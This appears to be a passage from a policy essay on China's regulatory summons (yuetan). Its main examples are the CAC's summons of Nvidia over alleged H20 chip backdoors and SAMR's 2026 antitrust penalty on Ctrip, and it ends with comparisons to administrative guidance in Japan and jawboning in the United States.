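By December 2026 the CAC had apparently neither publicly cleared the H20 nor declared it unsafe. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration opened investigation into Nvidia regarding chip security features* has only one timeline entry, dated the day of the summons, with the status "under deliberation". The database lists the matter as a "formal investigation", but the CAC's notice announced only a summons and a demand for documents. Chen pointed to Walmart, which was summoned in March 2025 and faced no further action.

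Geopolitechs put the likely maximum fine for Nvidia at 500,000 yuan, about $70,000. A more serious threat was a cybersecurity review, a separate procedure in which the authorities can keep a product out of critical infrastructure. The CAC opened one into the American memory-chip maker Micron on 31 March 2023 and announced on 21 May that Micron had failed. Operators of critical infrastructure then had to stop buying Micron's products, and other Chinese companies became wary of them too. Nvidia's H20 sales collapsed even though the CAC hadn't announced such a review.

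In a separate case, Chinese authorities announced a formal finding in September 2025 that Nvidia had violated antitrust law, as reported in Fortune's *China says Nvidia violated antitrust laws* (2025). The case concerned Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment. China had approved the purchase in 2020 after Nvidia promised to keep supplying Chinese customers. The finding did not address whether the H20 has backdoors.

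### Security, trade leverage or support for Chinese chips

If officials were mainly worried about security, they would likely have been strictest with sensitive users and sought a technical answer. The reported notices to buyers fit the first prediction. On 21 July, ten days before the summons, the Ministry of State Security also warned that foreign chips might contain backdoors, and suggested using Chinese chips for key confidential posts. Chen's unnamed sources close to the CAC described a fear that the United States could one day disable Nvidia chips remotely. That fear could exist even if the H20 has no backdoor, since Congress might order one in a later product.

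The lack of any published answer after 16 months counts against this explanation, although the CAC could have received one privately. The H200 imports also count against it. The H200 is from the same company and generation as the H20, so officials who suspected a hidden off switch in one would have reason to suspect it in the other. Letting ByteDance and Tencent import a limited number of H200s makes sense only if officials thought the risk was tolerable for private companies.

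The timing of the summons gives some support to the view that it was a bargaining move. It came days after trade talks in Stockholm, and the antitrust finding came during another round. But talks were frequent in 2025, so many dates would have fallen close to one. The summons would also give Beijing leverage only if Washington wanted the sales. By August Washington had a financial interest in them, because Trump had arranged for the government to take 15% of the revenue from H20 sales to China. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by DW, argued that Beijing saw the Americans as eager to sell and thought it could extract concessions on export licences.

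On that view, Beijing should have eased its restrictions when Washington offered more. It did not ease them when Trump cleared the far more powerful H200, but it allowed some imports in the months after his visit. McGuire's argument is consistent with both responses, since a government may hold out for a better offer and then accept one. This makes the argument hard to test without knowing what the two sides discussed in private.

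Support for Chinese chipmakers best explains the pattern from August 2025 onwards. If Beijing wanted to protect demand for chips from companies such as Huawei, it would keep restricting Nvidia's chips whatever Nvidia said about backdoors, and allow imports where Chinese chips could not yet do the work. The small, case-by-case approvals for the H200 seem to fit this policy. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown researcher quoted by Technopolis News, also thinks Beijing would rather build demand for its own chips than rely on better ones from Nvidia. American officials had themselves given Beijing a motive. According to Geopolitechs, Chinese scepticism about the H20 rose after two US cabinet members publicly called it outdated and said that selling it could slow Huawei's growth.

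Industrial policy explains the summons itself less convincingly. Officials who only wanted companies to buy from Huawei could have relied on private notices without asking Nvidia for documents about vulnerabilities and backdoors. A security concern accounts for that request, and the American proposals to track chips explain why the CAC made it in July 2025, more than a year and a half after the H20 went on sale.

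## Why do firms comply, and when do they not?

Companies seldom refuse a yuetan in public, even though ignoring one may not violate any order. They go along mainly because of what officials can do after the meeting. Ctrip, the travel platform, is the best-documented exception. It continued practices that two local regulators had objected to in 2025, and in July 2026 SAMR imposed a sanction of 5.18 billion yuan, about $760 million.

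### What makes a meeting effective

Much of the pressure to comply comes from the threat of harsher measures. A company that market regulators summon over exclusive contracts may later face an antitrust case. Fines under the Anti-Monopoly Law run from 1% to 10% of a year's turnover, according to *A Costly Trip* (2026), a briefing on the Ctrip decision by the law firm Slaughter and May.

Fines under the AI rules are far smaller, so AI companies probably worry more about approvals. Under the generative AI measures, a provider whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the CAC. A company planning to launch a model in a few months has good reason to avoid a dispute with the office that will handle the filing. Managers can fear a delay even if officials never threaten one. This motive is hard to document because outsiders cannot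 tell a punitive delay from an ordinary one.

Publicity adds to the pressure, since a notice alerts customers, investors and other agencies. ChinaTravelNews reported that Ctrip's parent, Trip.com Group, lost more than HK$60 billion (about $7.65 billion) in market value on the news of SAMR's investigation in January 2026. That was about ten times the eventual sanction. A yuetan would normally frighten investors less than an investigation, but a company that expects one to follow will want to settle the matter early.

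Managers also learn at a yuetan which practice officials object to and what change might satisfy them, which helps because Chinese laws on platforms and AI use broad terms. If officials summon competitors together, each company knows that its rivals have received the same demand. That makes it easier to give up a profitable practice that no company would want to abandon alone.

### The enforcement pyramid

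In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite described enforcement as a pyramid. At the base, where regulators should settle most cases, officials use persuasion. If a company does not respond, they move up to warning letters, then to civil and criminal penalties, and finally to suspending or revoking its licence. They move back down when the company cooperates. Ayres and Braithwaite argued that regulators can rely on persuasion more often when they have a severe sanction in reserve. For this to work, a company must believe that officials will go further if it refuses and stop if it complies.

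In 2023, SAMR and a State Council committee on competition set up a written version of yuetan for antitrust cases, called the "Three Letters and One Notice" system. As Ng describes it, officials first send a letter warning of an early risk. If the company does not fix the problem, or if suspected monopolistic conduct has already had harmful public effects, they send an interview notice. The company must then submit written corrective measures by a deadline. If it fails to fully correct the problem, or repeats the violation, officials may send a notice of investigation, which can lead to a penalty decision.

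Provincial regulators generally send the warning letter and hold the interview, while SAMR investigates and punishes. A company that receives a provincial warning therefore has to guess whether officials in Beijing will act on it.

### How Ctrip ignored two warnings

Ctrip sorted hotels into classes. "Special-card" hotels got the best placement in its search results but could not sell rooms on competing platforms. "Gold-card" hotels had to charge at least 20 yuan or 5% less on Ctrip than elsewhere, and hotels without a card could not charge more on Ctrip than on other platforms. According to Xinhua's *让平台经济规范向好* (2026), a Chinese report on SAMR's findings, Ctrip enforced these terms by comparing prices across platforms and using software called the "price-adjustment assistant" to cut prices that were too high. It also punished hotels by reducing their search traffic, removing their card or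 taking money from their deposits.

On 5 August 2025 the Guizhou provincial regulator summoned Ctrip, Tongcheng, Douyin, Meituan and Fliggy. Its complaints included forced exclusivity, technical interference with prices, and cancellations or surcharges after customers had booked, according to MLex's *China's Guizhou regulators summon leading tourism platforms over pricing practices* (2025). ChinaTravelNews' *Chinese regulator summons Trip.com, Tongcheng, Douyin, Meituan, and Fliggy over travel pricing* (2025) reported that officials urged the companies to obey the Price Law and the Anti-Monopoly Law.

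China Daily's *携程被约谈* (2025) reports that the Zhengzhou city regulator found Ctrip had violated the E-Commerce Law, and on 17 September held a yuetan to press the company to carry out the rectification order it had issued on 4 September. Officials told Ctrip to revise its contracts and pricing tools by a deadline, and to deal with complaints that merchants could not leave services they had been forced to join. They also promised follow-up inspections.

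Ng concludes that Ctrip made "no substantive progress", and the company's later account supports that judgement. In its list of corrective measures, published by National Business Daily (2026), Ctrip wrote that it had withdrawn the price-adjustment assistant, by then renamed "AI business assistant", in March 2026. That was six months after Zhengzhou's order and two months after SAMR opened its investigation. It stopped using another price-adjustment function only on the day of the penalty.

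Ctrip may have believed its conduct was legal. According to a homestay association in Yunnan province, the company denied any monopolistic conduct and attributed the disputes to "cognitive discrepancies". It later argued to SAMR that its terms benefited consumers and stopped hotels from using Ctrip's marketing while offering lower prices elsewhere. SAMR rejected both arguments.

While SAMR was investigating, regulators summoned Ctrip over other parts of its business. Caixin's *China Regulators Summon Trip.com, Alibaba Units Over Lending Practices* (2026) describes a February meeting with six travel platforms about consumer loans. In June three agencies, including SAMR and the CAC, summoned seven platforms over deceptive train-ticket sales and data privacy violations, according to Caixin's *Regulators Summon Trip.com, Meituan Over Train Ticket Sales Practices* (2026). A company summoned this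 often may come to see a yuetan as routine.

SAMR announced its penalty on 25 July. It confiscated 1.658 billion yuan in illegal gains and fined the company 3.521 billion yuan, according to Xinhua's *Chinese regulator fines Ctrip operator for monopoly abuses* (2026). It also ordered Ctrip to refund about 122 million yuan it had taken from hotels' deposits. The fine was 7.5% of the company's 2025 sales in China. Alibaba's 2021 fine was larger, at 18.2 billion yuan, but came to only 4% of its turnover. Ctrip accepted the decision the same day and promised 19 corrective measures, including an end to the special-card and gold-card schemes.

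### Why the local warnings carried little weight

The two local regulators could do little to Ctrip on their own. Under SAMR's 2023 rules, only SAMR and provincial regulators can bring abuse-of-dominance cases, so the Zhengzhou city office could not. SAMR handles conduct that crosses provincial borders, although it can assign a case to a province. Zhengzhou could use the E-Commerce Law, but the maximum fine under that law for serious restrictions on merchants is 2 million yuan, about 0.1% of the gains that SAMR later confiscated.

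Ng argues that provincial interviews should have carried the same weight as steps in the "Three Letters and One Notice" system, because officials could still refer the matter to SAMR. But neither local meeting was part of that system, and it is unclear whether SAMR ever sent Ctrip a warning letter or an interview notice. The company may have had no clear sign that a national investigation would come next.

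The case is also weaker evidence about yuetan than it first appears. Ng presents it as a case where talks failed, but in Zhengzhou Ctrip seems to have been slow to obey a formal order as well. It is not certain that SAMR acted because Ctrip had ignored the local regulators, because SAMR received many complaints about the company in 2025 and might have investigated anyway.

### When defiance pays

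A company might weigh the risk of defying regulators by estimating its average payoff. Suppose defiance brings it gains of G, but with probability p regulators escalate, take G away and add a fine F. If complying earns it nothing extra, defiance is worth (1 − p)G − pF on average, which is positive when p is below G/(G + F).

With G at 1.66 billion yuan and F at 3.52 billion, the threshold is 1.66/5.18, or about 32%. A company that cared only about average profit would defy regulators if it thought the chance of escalation was lower than that.

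This is an illustration, and nobody outside Ctrip knows what its managers expected. The figure for G is also uncertain. SAMR counted the commission on bookings for which Ctrip had reduced the hotel's price. As Slaughter and May point out, this count leaves out any gains from exclusivity, which SAMR could not measure, and may include bookings that customers would have made anyway.

The calculation also ignores reputational damage and other losses. If those were as large as the whole sanction, the threshold would fall to 16%. But complying also costs money. Citic Securities estimated that each 1% cut in Ctrip's commission rate would reduce its adjusted net profit by about 10%, according to Huang Qingchun (2026) in the business outlet Huxiu. If giving up the card schemes meant lower commissions, Ctrip would also have faced that loss had it complied in 2025.

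Managers' expectations matter even more. In 2025 the main precedents were Alibaba and Meituan, which SAMR had fined 4% and 3% of turnover without confiscating any gains. The table applies the 4% rate to Ctrip's 2025 sales in China, which Beijing News (2026) puts at 46.96 billion yuan.

| What the company expects | Defiance pays if the chance of escalation is below |
|---|---|
| It loses all its gains and pays a 7.5% fine, as in July 2026 | 32% |
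| It loses all its gains and pays a 4% fine | 47% |
| It pays a 4% fine but keeps its gains | 88% |
| It faces the July 2026 sanction, but can avoid all of it by complying in August 2025 | about 3% |

The last row starts from Ctrip's position in August 2025, when it had already made most of the gains. If those gains had built up evenly over about six years, Ctrip would have earned about 0.14 billion yuan from six more months of defiance while risking the full 5.18 billion. Complying would then have been the obvious choice, as long as regulators did not punish the company for its past conduct. If Ctrip expected them to punish that conduct anyway, it had much less reason to stop. An offer of leniency can therefore matter as much to a company's decision as the size of the fine.

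### Laxity and harshness

The chance of escalation may also depend on the political moment. Zhang (2022), in *Agility Over Stability*, argues that Chinese platform regulation swings between lax and harsh. Top leaders have great power but lack detailed information. While they promote growth and innovation, agencies avoid strict enforcement, companies lobby for favourable treatment, and censorship mutes public complaints. Problems build up until leaders fear for social stability and intervene, and agencies at every level then begin enforcing rules aggressively. A 2021 draft of the article compared this to "bang-bang control" in engineering, in which a controller switches between two states, like a simple thermostat that turns a heater fully on or off.

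Zhang's main example is the campaign that began in late 2020. The authorities told the financial company Ant Group to cancel its stock market listing 48 hours before trading was due to start. In July 2021 the CAC opened a cybersecurity investigation into Didi two days after the company listed in New York. If enforcement swings like this, a company has reason to ignore warnings in quiet years and to agree to almost anything during a campaign. The Ctrip case fits the pattern of ignoring warnings in quiet years. Slaughter and May call it SAMR's first significant action against a tech company since the Alibaba and Meituan cases of 2021, so Ctrip had seen several years of relative calm when Guizhou summoned it.

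Zhang's argument explains 2020 and 2021 better than it explains the past year. Li (2025), in *China vows accountability for arbitrary enforcement as govt checks drop 33%*, reports that China's cabinet promised in December 2025 to hold officials "seriously accountable" for abusing their enforcement powers against businesses, and that its campaign had already cut inspections by nearly a third. A month later SAMR opened its case against Ctrip. Beijing was restraining routine enforcement while pursuing a dominant platform, which does not look like a single swing toward stricter or looser enforcement.

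### Criticisms and replies

Outsiders often cannot check what a yuetan achieved. Zhengzhou promised follow-up inspections of Ctrip, but hotel owners could not tell from the public notice whether Ctrip would meet its deadline. The delay also hurt them, since almost a year passed between the Guizhou meeting and the penalty. A yuetan gives them no refund and no formal finding to use in a lawsuit, but a penalty decision can help with both. SAMR ordered Ctrip to return the deposits, and after SAMR's decision against Alibaba, JD.com recovered 1 billion yuan from Alibaba in 2023.

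Defenders can reply that a yuetan is fast and takes few resources. SAMR took about six months to decide the Ctrip case, in which it inspected premises, consulted technical experts and analysed more than 10,000 gigabytes of data. It could not do that for every complaint, whereas Guizhou put its demands to five companies in one afternoon. This is a good reason to start with a yuetan when the company can easily fix the problem, as with the missing labels at ByteDance, but a weaker one when the practice is central to the company's profits and other businesses lose money each day it continues.

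Ng proposes to keep the interview but make its consequences more predictable. Regulators would publish deadlines for correction, have outside auditors check the results, and set clearer rules for when a case goes to SAMR. Audits would address the problem of companies reporting their own compliance. Stricter referral rules would make local warnings more believable, but they could also send SAMR many more cases, and one purpose of the interview is to save SAMR's resources.

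Critics also object that officials can use yuetan arbitrarily, since they have wide discretion over which companies to call. Zhang warns that aggressive intervention without strong judicial oversight risks over-enforcement and abuse. Defenders usually reply that the meeting lets a company correct a problem before officials punish it. Ctrip, for example, had five months between the Guizhou meeting and SAMR's investigation to correct its conduct. But a company that has done nothing wrong gains little from this chance, because it must either pay for changes that the law may not require or risk an investigation.

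Neither side has good measurements of how yuetan affect companies. A fair test would compare summoned companies with similar ones that weren't summoned, but officials tend to summon the companies with the worst problems. Much of the evidence on corrections also comes from the companies themselves. Environmental yuetan are easier to study, because monitoring stations record a city's air pollution whether or not the environment ministry has summoned its leaders. Any effect found in cities would apply only partly to companies, because a mayor's promotion depends on superiors in the government and the Party, while a company's managers also answer to shareholders and may profit from continuing the conduct that officials want corrected.

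### Similar pressure in Japan and the United States

Japanese ministries have long influenced companies through non-binding administrative guidance. In 1965 the trade ministry asked steelmakers to cut production. Sumitomo Metal refused, but gave way after the ministry threatened to restrict its imports of coking coal. As with a yuetan, the request mattered because the ministry controlled something else the company needed. Since 1994, Japan's Administrative Procedure Act has forbidden officials to treat a company worse for declining their guidance, and the company can usually ask for the request in writing. Under Article 58 of China's Cybersecurity Law, by contrast, a company may not decline.

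Americans call informal official pressure on companies "jawboning". In 1962 President Kennedy publicly attacked steelmakers for raising prices, and they reversed the increase within days. Courts set limits when officials use such pressure to suppress speech. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that had sent book distributors notices about "objectionable" books, which police officers followed up with visits. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Court confirmed that officials may not coerce companies into punishing or suppressing someone else's speech. Such claims are hard to win because plaintiffs must connect the pressure to their own harm. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Court rejected a suit over government pressure on social media companies because the plaintiffs had not shown that connection clearly enough.
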